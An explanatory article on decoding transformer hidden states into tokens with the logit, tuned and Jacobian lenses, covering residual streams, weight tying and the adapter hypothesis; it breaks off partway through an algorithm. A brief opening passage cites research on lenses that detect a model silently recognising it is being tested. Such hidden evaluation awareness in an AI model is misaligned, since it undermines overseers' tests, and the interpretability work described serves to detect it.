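# Decoding the hidden states of pretrained transformers into tokens, and what this shows about their first and last layers

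## What is a hidden state, and what does it mean to project one back to tokens?

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of items, usually pieces of text called tokens, through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Between any two layers, the network holds a vector, or long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called a hidden state. Nobody decided in advance what its numbers should represent, but researchers can apply the model's last step to it early, skipping any remaining layers, to get a ranked list of tokens. Tools that do this are called lenses, and researchers have used them since 2020 to follow a computation from input to output.

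Anyone who reads a model's unspoken reasoning from its hidden states has to know at which depths the decoded tokens are meaningful. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether a lens can reveal that a model has recognised a test when the model doesn't write that it has. It takes readings between 38% and 92% of the way through the network, because earlier work had found meaningful content there.

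### From text to prediction

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. The vocabulary, the set of possible tokens, is fixed and typically has 30,000 to 130,000 entries (Guha 2026, *Representational Capacity*). The embedding matrix W_E has one row per entry, and each row is a vector of length d (768 to 8,192 numbers, in Guha's range). A token's row serves as its first hidden state, h_0, though some models also add a vector for the token's position. So "bank" starts from the same row in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans, and the layers have to distinguish the two meanings.

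Each layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over the positions open to it, and adds up information from them in those proportions. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector into a wider space, applies a simple nonlinear function there, and multiplies the result back down to length d. Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it:

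h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here ℓ counts layers, and f_ℓ is the combined output of both blocks in the next layer. (Because of attention, f_ℓ also depends on the states at other positions, which the notation leaves out.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll this rule into a sum in which the state after any layer equals the starting embedding plus the output of every block so far. The running vector at one position is called the residual stream. A layer can remove a component from it only by adding the negative of that component.

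After the last layer, L, the model converts the final state into one score per vocabulary token:

logits = W_U · norm(h_L)

The normalization rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The unembedding matrix W_U, like W_E, has one row per token. A token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalized state. If all rows have the same length, the token with the highest score is the one whose row is closest in direction to the state. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

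Interpretability papers often omit normalization from their equations. Barez and colleagues do so because, for a fixed input, it is close to a linear map that can be folded into the neighbouring weights, plus a single scale factor. The omission matters somewhat for a lens, because the scale factor changes the tokens' probabilities, though not their ranking, and the learned per-coordinate factors can change the ranking too.

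Some 2026 models also depart from the single running sum. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 43-layer model, carries four coupled streams where the standard design has one. Its update, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, write it, is

X_{l+1} = H_res · X_l + H_post^T · F(H_pre · X_l)

where X_l stacks the four vectors, H_pre blends them into one input for the block F, H_post distributes the block's output among them, and H_res mixes the streams with one another. From the second layer on, the four vectors point in fairly different directions (their average cosine similarity, a measure on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, is 0.404), so anyone decoding this model must first decide which stream, or which blend, to decode. The mixing matters mainly in the first half. When Zhao and colleagues switched it off in layers 22 to 42, perplexity, a measure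 of prediction error, rose by 1.9%; in layers 0 to 21 it rose by 41%. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) replaces the plain sum altogether, with a weighted sum of earlier outputs whose weights vary from token to token. Almost all the work on lenses assumes the simple equation.

### What the projection assumes

W_U can multiply a hidden state from any layer, not just layer L, because the states all have the same length. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, describe this as treating any layer's hidden state as if it were the output of the last layer. The result is a readout, the vocabulary ranked by score. Lenses differ in what they do to the state before multiplying it by W_U.

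Multiplying any vector of length d by W_U yields a ranked list of tokens, even if the vector is random noise. The list alone is therefore no evidence that the hidden state contained anything like tokens. The residual sum gives some reason to expect meaningful lists, since later layers add to the same vector that W_U eventually multiplies. But different layers may encode information differently in vectors of the same length. A direction that favours "France" at the last layer might represent something quite different at the third.

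Even a clean readout is ambiguous, because a language model's input and output use the same vocabulary. In the text "Paris is the capital of", the hidden state at the last token might decode to "of", the current token, or to "France", the next one. In a text like "ha ha ha", the current and next tokens are the same, so the readout cannot distinguish them.

A hidden state can also decode to a word that is neither the current token nor the next one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", and decoded its hidden states with a lens they developed. Readouts from the middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In the last few layers, the readouts switched to the next token. On their account, the hidden state at the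 first layer encodes little more than the identity of the current token, so the content shifts from the current token to the next one between the first and last layers.

### Causal and masked models

Whether the last layer's hidden state should decode to the token at its own position or to the next one depends on the model's training objective. A causal model learns to predict the next token from the current and earlier ones. A masked model learns to restore missing tokens at their own positions, using context on both sides. In the classic recipe, training picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of these with a blank marker and some with a random token, and the model predicts the originals.

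Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same architecture on the same data with causal and masked objectives, then estimated how much information the hidden states at each layer carry about their input tokens. To make this practical, they grouped 5 million states per layer into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster labels in place of the vectors. In the causal model, information about the input token fell steadily with depth while information about the next token rose. In the masked model, information about the input token fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. The models were small and clustering gives a coarse estimate, but the experiment shows why decoding the current token from a state near the top can mean different things. In a causal model, that token is information remaining from the input, while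 in a masked model it is the token the model is trained to predict.

Masked models also complicate the decoding itself. Dar and colleagues point out that GPT models end in a single multiplication by the output matrix, whereas BERT, a masked model, has a small nonlinear network before that matrix. Multiplying a BERT state by the matrix alone therefore skips part of the model's output step.

Masked prediction is still used in diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many steps. The diffusion model in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is the same transformer as its causal counterpart, except that every position can attend to every other and an extra input gives the current noise level. The layers of diffusion models may have different roles from those of causal models. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational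 Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tested models by skipping layers and found substantial redundancy in the early layers of those trained with the diffusion objective from the start. Results about the first layers of causal models may well not apply to diffusion models.

### Tied and untied matrices

W_E and W_U have the same shape, so a developer can tie them, which means using one table for both. Developers do this mostly to save parameters. In the Pythia family, which keeps two tables, they take up over 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). GPT-2, BERT and Gemma tie their matrices, while OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't. Qwen3 ties them in models up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion.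 Llama 3 doesn't tie them, but *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 among the tied models.

Whether a model is tied makes a large difference to a lens. In a tied model, h_0 is the token's own row of W_U (leaving position aside), and the dot product of a vector with itself is high, so a readout at the very bottom will tend to show the input token. In an untied model, the two rows for a token need not be similar, and in practice they hardly are. Lopardo and colleagues compared them in an untied version of OLMo-1B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012. Even after they fitted the best linear map from one table to the other, the average was only 0.574. So if decoding an early state of an untied model with W_U doesn't produce "of", that is very weak evidence that the state no longer contains "of".

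One can also decode hidden states with the input embedding table, W_E, instead of the output table. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), who present the visualisation tool *InTraVisTo*, report that in untied models such as Mistral, the input table gives more sensible tokens for earlier layers and the output table for later ones. Their default decoder therefore shifts from the input table to the output table in proportion to depth. When they decoded the same states with each table separately, they often found both the current token and the next one throughout the stack, even in the first layers. They did not count how often this happened, but it suggests that a readout's change from the current token to the next one can come from the choice of table as well as from the model.

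In a tied model, the shared table ends up more like an output table than an input table. Lopardo and colleagues aligned the shared table of a tied OLMo-1B with each table of the untied version, and it matched the output table (0.719) better than the input table (0.525). The two versions had somewhat different training data, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering. The output role probably dominates because the output table is right next to the training loss and gets a stronger learning signal early on. The first layers of a tied model therefore receive vectors shaped mainly for prediction, and have to do any work of converting them into something more useful.

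### The adapter hypothesis

An embedding row identifies a token, and the final hidden state has to rank candidates for the next one. Neither is an obvious format for working out, for example, that a question concerns Italy. According to the adapter hypothesis, the first layers of a transformer mainly convert token vectors into an internal format that the middle layers share (an input adapter), and the last layers mainly convert that format into scores for the next token (an output adapter).

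Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model on this plan. Two layers, the "prelude", embed the input into an internal space, a core of four layers runs in a loop, and two more layers, the "coda", translate the result back. The network is effectively 132 layers deep when the loop runs 32 times. They justify the design with earlier studies of ordinary transformers, in which the end layers looked distinct and the middle ones interchangeable. The model trained well and improved with more passes on some reasoning tasks. This shows that the division of labour can work when it is built into the architecture, but not whether ordinary models learn it without being designed to. Gurnee and colleagues do, however, divide a trained model into an early "sensory" band, a middle "workspace" from about 38% to 92% of depth, and a late "motor"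 band.

The obvious alternative to the adapter hypothesis is gradual refinement, in which every layer does much the same kind of work, moving the state a little closer to the prediction, so no boundary separates the first or last layers from the rest. Half of the adapter hypothesis could also be true without the other, since a model might have a clear output adapter but no clear input adapter. Four predictions help to distinguish these possibilities.

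1. *The type of readout changes near both ends.* Early readouts should show the input or nothing legible, middle ones should show content that is neither input nor next token, and late ones the next token. Part of this comes for free, because at layer L a lens that ends in norm and W_U reproduces the model's own output. The informative part is how abrupt the changes are and how far from the ends they fall.

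2. *Middle layers tolerate removal and reordering better than end layers.* If the middle layers all read and write one format, the loss of one leaves its neighbours with input they can still use, while the loss of a converter does not. This is suggestive rather than decisive. Damage at the first layer passes through every later one, and after the last layer nothing remains to repair it, so the ends could be fragile without being adapters.

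3. *Retraining only the ends is enough for new inputs or outputs.* With the middle frozen, new first layers should suffice for an unfamiliar vocabulary or for images, and new last layers for a new kind of output. A fair test compares the result with a frozen middle of random weights, in case the retrained ends are doing the whole task on their own.

4. *The same boundaries appear in measurements that use no lens.* Gurnee and colleagues concede that their illegible early readouts have two explanations: the first third of the network may contain nothing that corresponds to words, or the lens may simply fail there. More readouts from the same lens cannot settle that.

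## How does the logit lens work, and does it show the input or the prediction?

The logit lens applies a model's own last step, normalization followed by the unembedding matrix, to the hidden state at an earlier layer. It needs no training, and most later lenses are modifications of it. Two independent experiments with this idea in 2020 gave seemingly opposite results. BERT's hidden states decoded to the input tokens, while GPT-2's decoded to guesses about the next token.

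### Skipping the remaining layers

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final state equals the state at any earlier layer ℓ plus everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from this sum. Written in terms of h_ℓ, the model's output is

logits = W_U · norm(h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ) + f_{ℓ+1}(h_{ℓ+1}) + … + f_{L−1}(h_{L−1}))

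This equation is exact. Setting all the f terms to zero leaves the logit lens:

readout(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

So the readout is the prediction the model would make if the layers after ℓ added nothing. Replacing their output with zero is somewhat arbitrary, though. If the later layers add much the same vector for every text, leaving it out systematically biases the readout towards some tokens.

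A small example shows how later layers can change the logits after the readout. It has a vocabulary of three tokens, vectors of length two, and no normalization. The rows of W_U are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). The hidden state at layer ℓ is (2, 1), and the later layers add (−1.5, 1.5), so the final state is (0.5, 2.5). Each token's logit is the dot product of its row with the state.

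| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits at layer ℓ | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Readout at layer ℓ | 73% | 27% | under 1% |
| Final logits | 0.5 | 2.5 | −3 |
| Model's output | 12% | 88% | under 1% |

Let A be the current token and B the next one. The top token in the readout at layer ℓ is then A, the input, while the model's final output is B, the prediction. The readout correctly shows what the model would produce if it stopped at layer ℓ, but it is a poor forecast of what the model will produce after the remaining layers. The readout also contains more information than its top token, since it already gives B a probability of 27%.

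The update in the example lowers A's score and raises B's. If the later layers had added only (0, 1.5), B's probability would have been 62%, against 38% for A. To reach 88% by raising B alone, they would have had to add 3 to its score. Lowering the current token's score therefore lets the later layers favor the next token with a smaller update, and some real models have neurons that do this.

### BERT's hidden states decode to the input

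In January 2020, Kao, Wu and colleagues fed the hidden states from every layer of BERT into its output head, the small network that produces its token scores (*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*). In training, that head had only received states from the last layer. They used ordinary sentences with no blanks and counted how often a position decoded to its own input token. In the intermediate layers of most models they tried, this happened more than 80% of the time. The models included several sizes of ALBERT, a BERT variant in which all layers share one set of weights. Results were similar on three datasets.

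They printed one sentence, "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", as decoded at each layer. The table gives the readouts at four layers for the parts of the sentence that changed:

| Layer | "it's" | "bittersweet" | "and" | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ##ningtonme s | bittersweet | trix | fine |
| 3 | it was s | bittersweet | and | of |
| 8 | it's | bittersweet | and | of |
| 12 | .'s | sadseet | and | of |

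Layer 8 decodes to the exact input. At layer 3, the apostrophe becomes "was", which isn't in the sentence but would fit after "it", and at layer 12, a piece of "bittersweet" becomes "sad". Both errors look like guesses at which token belongs in that position. For most positions in an intact sentence, the best guess is the token already there.

Layer 0, the embeddings themselves, was one exception to the 80% figure, even though BERT is a tied model. The nonlinear part of BERT's output head learned to process last-layer states, so it may well distort a raw embedding.

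The other exception was BERT-large, whose early layers especially decoded much worse than those of BERT-base. Both models have residual connections and normalization, so Kao and colleagues argued that these alone don't make the input readable at every layer. They concluded that most layers change the state only a little, and found that the input usually stayed readable even after they duplicated layers.

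### GPT-2's hidden states decode to guesses

Later that year the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried the same thing on the largest GPT-2 and gave the logit lens its name. This model has 48 layers, vectors of length 1,600 and a single table for 50,257 tokens. The main test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

After the first layer, the top token was almost never the input token. In the earliest layers it was sometimes nonsense and sometimes a shallow guess at the next token, with the right part of speech but little else. The guesses improved with depth. After "an aut", one readout was "oreceptor", which deeper layers changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", but the model ended up predicting a comma instead of the correct "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually among the leading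 candidates, even where it wasn't yet ranked first.

To compare whole distributions rather than top tokens, nostalgebraist used KL divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. By this measure, the readout after one layer was already more like the final output, 47 layers later, than like the input. But KL divergence isn't a distance, and two readers of the post pointed out that a sharp drop in divergence from the output doesn't imply an equally sharp departure from the input. They suggested measuring against the input directly, which still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The input token often fell only to a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is still high in a vocabulary of 50,257. How far it fell depended on context, and the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed quite differently across the layers.

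Each position has one vector, which starts as the embedding of token t and has to end as a prediction of token t+1. The longer the vector resembles t, the fewer layers remain to turn it into t+1. The input seemed to vanish at once, whereas nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from early layers that look like the input to late ones that look like the output. Yet GPT-2 has to retain information about its input. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", it correctly predicted the second "plasma", although the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. To copy a word from an earlier position, a late layer has to use attention, which can read only that position's state at the same depth, not the original embedding. So the state at the first "plasma" must still have identified the word deep in the network.

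The post and its comments contain several attempts at an answer:

- The state might encode the word indirectly, as "the kind of word that comes after plasma". nostalgebraist doubted this. Each layer has its own weights and would have to learn the code separately, and the early readouts would look like guesses made without context. Often they did, but often they were oddities such as "Garland".
- The input might be stored in directions that barely affect any token's score. nostalgebraist thought it unlikely that a model squeezing 50,257 tokens into 1,600 dimensions would leave any of them idle. It might, however, borrow the directions of tokens that are nearly impossible in the context, and clear them before the end.

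The oddities are weak evidence either way about how GPT-2 works. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top tokens in early logit-lens readouts are mostly outside the thousand most frequent. Nearly all of the vocabulary is outside that thousand, so a lens that produced more or less arbitrary tokens would give the same result.

Later work on the 12-layer GPT-2 Small explains much of this. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), parts of the network that use the input token's identity often rely more on the output of the first feed-forward block than on the embedding. Subtracting the embedding from the residual stream after that block slightly lowered the average loss on 3,000 documents, from 3.047 to 3.044. So the first layer seems to write a new representation of the token, and the later layers barely need the original embedding. The residual stream still encodes the token's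 identity, but not in the direction that W_U decodes back to the same token.

### The training objective decides which token to expect

BERT is a masked model and GPT-2 a causal one, so they learn to output different tokens. Kao and colleagues gave BERT a sentence with no masked tokens, so the correct output at each position was the input token itself. Their result therefore reflects the prediction as much as the input, and it conflicts with the GPT-2 result much less than it seems to.

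BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture, size and data, so comparing them can't establish that the objective is responsible. The 2019 experiment by Voita and colleagues provides better evidence because it varied only the objective. In one test of the masked model, they replaced some tokens with random ones, as training does, so that the input token and the correct output differed. At those positions, information about the random token fell with depth while information about the original rose. The token that reappears in a masked model's last layers is thus the model's prediction, which happens to match the input when the sentence is intact.

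They also trained a translation model, whose encoder serves as a control because its states represent the source sentence for the decoder and aren't used to predict tokens directly. Information about the input token also declined with depth in the encoder, but much less sharply than in the causal model. This suggests that much of the causal model's loss of input information comes from having to predict something else, rather than from depth alone.

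The information estimates were coarse, but a second method produced very similar curves. For each of 100 common words, Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of easily confused words ("is" with "are" and "was", for example) and checked how often a state's nearest neighbours were the same word. The findings also held across two language pairs, several dataset sizes and different random starts, though all the models had only six layers.

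One of nostalgebraist's readers wondered whether the late appearance of "plasma" was the same forgetting and recall that Voita and colleagues had seen in masked models. It probably isn't, because a masked model recovers a token at that token's own position, whereas GPT-2 predicted "plasma" at the position before it, copying it from elsewhere in the text.

Diffusion language models also learn to fill in masked tokens, and *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applies the logit lens to them at every layer and every step of the filling-in. The readouts' agreement with the finished text grew gradually with depth in two small models, MDLM and SEDD, but appeared abruptly at particular layers in two large ones, DREAM and LLaDA. DREAM's output is offset by one position, as in a causal model, so without a correction each readout would be compared with the wrong token.

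### Causal models that keep the input at the top

The training objective doesn't fully determine whether the logit lens shows the input or the prediction, because some causal models behave differently from GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In BLOOM, the input token also had a very high probability at many of these layers, well above that of any plausible next token.

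A newer model has something close to the gradual flip that nostalgebraist looked for but did not find. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. On a passage about the Fourier transform, layers 0 to 6 mostly decoded to the input, and layers 21 to 26 to the next token or something close in meaning. Fragments such as "ReusableCell", a name from computer code, appeared in between. Tokens also switched at different depths: "musical" remained the top token until layer 20, while "of" disappeared after layer 6. Over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, with any token in the top five counted as a match, the crossover from input to next token came at around layer 17 on average.

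Even when the crossover comes late, the model may already have a prediction before then. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) decoded eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with learned maps instead of the plain logit lens. They divided the network into three phases. During the first, the share of positions where the model's final prediction was already the top candidate rose from 20% to 35%. The comparison with Gemma is loose because these are different models, but part of the apparent delay could come from the lens.

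### Does weight tying explain the exceptions?

Weight tying is an obvious possible reason that early layers decode to the input token, because a tied model starts from that token's row of W_U. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) notes that GPT-2's rows are nearly perpendicular to one another, so an embedding scores highly for its own token and close to zero for the rest. The logit lens should therefore return the input token until the layers add enough to outweigh its embedding.

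*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that in untied models, the direct path from the embedding to W_U mainly captures which tokens tend to follow which. The readout before the first layer should therefore be a crude guess at the next token. A tied model can't make this guess well without any layers, because the score for "York" after "New" is the dot product of their two embedding rows (leaving normalization aside), which is also the score for "New" after "York". It needs at least one layer to score the two orders differently.

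Gemma-2-2B ties its tables. BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M do too, as their parameter counts confirm. BLOOM's vocabulary has about 250,000 entries, each with a vector of length 1,024, so one table has about 257 million parameters. The layers account for nearly all the rest of the 560 million, so there is no room for a second table.

But GPT-2's embeddings are tied too, and there the input token is no longer ranked first after one layer. Tying therefore can't be the whole explanation. It lets W_U decode an early state back to the input, but doesn't determine how many layers this lasts.

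How strongly the early layers overwrite the embedding may matter more. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked in the OPT family for feed-forward neurons that respond only to one token or a few variants of it. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 of them. One that responds to "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Over 80% of these neurons push against the token that triggers them, much as the update in the three-token example pushed against A. Smaller OPT models have fewer such neurons, which might be why the input lingers in OPT-125M. Nobody has shown this directly, and it wouldn't explain why GPT-2 Small, a model of about the same size, no longer needs the embedding after one layer.

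The best evidence on the effect of tying itself comes from pairs of tied and untied models. Lopardo and colleagues decoded the two versions of OLMo-1B with the tuned lens, which adds a learned map for each layer, and measured how far each readout was from the model's final prediction. At the input, the gap was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. This gap narrowed over the following layers. Two other pairs, GPT-Neo with Pythia and Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern, although the Qwen3 models also differ in size. So a tied model starts further from its prediction, even when the lens can learn a correction.

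They traced this to training. During the first 1,000 steps of a tied OLMo-1B, the output side supplied about 70% of the learning signal that reached the shared table. Multiplying the input side's signal by five made the table slightly more like a separate input table (average similarity rose from 0.216 to 0.222) and slightly less like an output table (0.384 to 0.369). They expected this shift, but it brought no consistent gain on benchmarks. They trained each version only once, and later layers might fully compensate for a poor start. They also didn't count how often the plain logit lens returned the input token in each version, which would directly test whether tying causes such readouts.

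A result from Mistral-7B hints that the shift from input to prediction can occur without tied embeddings. Lys and colleagues measured how close the model's hidden states were to the vectors of the current and next tokens, and found a transition like Gemma's, though at a different depth. Mistral has separate input and output embedding tables, so the result depends on which table the token vectors come from.

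### Why the lens works at all

W_U learns to decode the last layer's states, and nothing in training requires it to work on any other layer. nostalgebraist illustrated the problem with an imaginary model that computes exactly what GPT-2 does, except that each layer first rotates its input. The rotations would preserve all the information, but W_U would be useless on every layer except the last. A reader raised the same concern by asking why dimension 12 should mean the same thing in layer 2 as in layer 4.

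Residual connections explain most of this. In a network without them, one could shuffle the coordinates between two layers and adjust the neighbouring weights to match, without affecting the rest of the network. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to its input coordinate by coordinate, so both have to use the same order. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) explains that any shuffle therefore has to be the same at every layer, from the embedding to the output. The rotating model is still possible, since a layer could learn to add the difference between the rotated vector and the original. But this would take a large update, whereas a layer can leave the vector unchanged by adding nothing.

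Training also discourages large updates. Weight decay, a standard penalty, is proportional to the sum of a model's squared weights. If the size of an update is proportional to the size of the weights, which is only roughly true, a change of size 1 made by one layer adds a penalty of 1, while the same change spread evenly over 48 layers adds 48 × (1/48)², or about 0.02. nostalgebraist argues that a model will therefore tend to change the vector a little at a time, and intermediate states will resemble partly finished outputs.

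Belrose and colleagues found some direct evidence of this step-by-step improvement in Pythia 6.9B. To a first-order approximation, a small update lowers the loss when it points against the loss gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At every layer, at least 95% of updates pointed at least slightly against the gradient. The alignment was far stronger than chance but weak in absolute terms, as the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. Squaring the cosine gives the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient, so at most 0.25% of that squared length pointed towards a lower loss. Most of each update does something that this measure doesn't capture, such as preparing information for later layers or other positions.

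These reasons explain a smooth path better than GPT-2's abrupt start. Lombardo and colleagues found that updates were roughly perpendicular to the residual stream throughout their eight models. If each update is also perpendicular to the embedding and equal to it in length, the embedding's cosine similarity with the state after n updates is 1/√(n+1). That is 0.71 after one layer, which would normally keep the input token on top in a tied model, and still 0.14 after 48 layers. The input would fade slowly, roughly as it does in Gemma. For the input token to lose the top place after one layer, that layer has to add a vector that is much longer than the embedding or points against it.

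Because the input token fades slowly, it also lingers while the model predicts the next one. To test whether this does harm, Lys and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of 150 million parameters and scaled down the residual stream at a single layer, so that the layer received its full input but passed on less of it. Doing this at the first layer consistently improved the validation loss. When they let the model learn where to scale, training placed the scaling near the end of the network instead, and accuracy on four text datasets rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. These gains are small, so the lingering input token seems to do little harm.

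Residual connections don't guarantee a legible readout either. GPT-Neo-2.7B has them and, like GPT-2, is a causal model that uses the same table for input and output embeddings. Yet Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions with the logit lens before layer 21 of 32. If the model's earlier states contain a prediction in directions that W_U doesn't match, a suitable change of coordinates should make it readable.

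## How do the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens correct for differences between layers?

The logit lens decodes every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates. When a layer uses different coordinates, the lens can give a high probability to the wrong token. For example, a model without normalization might have a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, whose rows in W_U are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the hidden state at layer ℓ is (2, 0) and the later layers rotate it by 90 degrees to (0, 2), the logit lens at layer ℓ gives A a probability of 88%, while the model gives B a probability of 88%. The hidden state at layer ℓ contains everything needed to predict B, but in coordinates that don't match W_U's.

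If we knew the rotation, we could apply it to the hidden state before multiplying by W_U. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both work this way, with one matrix per layer. The tuned lens learns its matrix by trying to match the model's final prediction, while the Jacobian lens computes its matrix from the effects of small changes to the hidden state. In this example, both would find the 90-degree rotation. In real models their readouts often differ, because later layers compute things as well as changing coordinates, and a map from layer ℓ to the output can include the results of that computation.

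### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues made two changes to the logit lens. Instead of setting the later layers' output to zero, the tuned lens adds a learned constant vector b_ℓ, which can stand in for whatever those layers add to every text. It also multiplies the hidden state by a learned d × d matrix A_ℓ, which can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates:

readout(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

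Each pair (A_ℓ, b_ℓ) is called a translator. It starts out identical to the logit lens, with A_ℓ = I (the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged) and b_ℓ = 0. Training then adjusts the translator to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the readout, while the model stays frozen. The target is the model's own prediction because a translator trained on the actual next tokens could learn facts about text that the model hasn't learned, and its readouts would then overstate how useful the hidden state is to the model.

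Training the tuned lens took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 66 million in total. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this needed considerably more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens shows nothing interpretable before layer 21, but the tuned lens finds plausible predictions in those earlier layers. So the earlier states contain useful information about the next token, although the tuned lens is trained and may be doing some of the predicting itself. It had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested, including models of up to 20 billion parameters, and its results varied less between separately trained models.

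In 2021, nostalgebraist tried a simpler fix for GPT-Neo, skipping all the remaining layers except the last, but it only partly worked. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on BLOOM 560M with and without the last layer in place, and the tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens in both cases.

### How biased is the logit lens?

A lens is unbiased if it gives each token the right probability on average, even if it is wrong at individual positions. To measure the logit lens's bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability it gives each token over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages, which would be zero for an unbiased lens.

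In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias relative to the model's own output was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. That is about 600 times the difference between the average outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, which is 0.0068 bits.

A lens's bias affects how one should interpret changes from layer to layer. If the logit lens underrates "the" at layer 10 in nearly every text, then the probability of "the" will nearly always rise between layer 10 and the output. Anyone could predict that rise without seeing the text, so it can't be a response to something the model has just computed about the text. Belrose and colleagues point out that one could make money by betting against such a lens. The tuned lens has a much lower bias, as expected, since it includes a learned constant at each layer.

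### Do the coordinates change gradually?

Belrose and colleagues studied how the format of hidden states changes with depth by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across texts. In Pythia 12B, two outlier coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. After removing these coordinates, the researchers found that layers were steadily less alike the farther apart they were.

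Similarly, a translator trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss. The loss was larger when the two layers' covariances were less alike (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78). It was also larger when a translator trained on a layer with the outliers was used on an earlier layer without them than in the opposite direction.

So neighbouring layers of this model share most of their format, but no single format lasts from the first layer to the last. This fits gradual refinement a little better than the adapter hypothesis, which predicts that the middle layers share one format. However, the middle layers may still be able to use one another's output if the format changes slowly, and a translator that transfers well between two layers shows only that their formats are similar enough for predicting the next token.

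Translators also work on models closely related to the one they were trained on. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning apparently left the coordinates of the hidden states mostly unchanged.

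A trained map might still rely on correlations that the model doesn't use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens and removed them from the model's hidden states. Removing these directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, so the lens and the model use similar features. But they might use these features differently, since the model could need ten more layers to turn a feature into an answer that the lens produces in one step.

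### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a lens that doesn't learn to predict the output at all. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of one vector with respect to another. Here, the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of a final state changes when one slightly changes coordinate j of an earlier hidden state. Attention carries information forward, so a change at position t can affect the final state at t and at every later position t′. The lens averages over all of these:

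J_ℓ = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

readout(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens where J_ℓ = I. The Jacobian lens has no learned constant, so it leaves out any vector that the later layers would add regardless of h_ℓ. Its readout is therefore a list of the tokens that this hidden state would tend to promote, now or later, rather than an estimate of the final state.

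The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the hidden states at every layer and position. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text like the model's training data.
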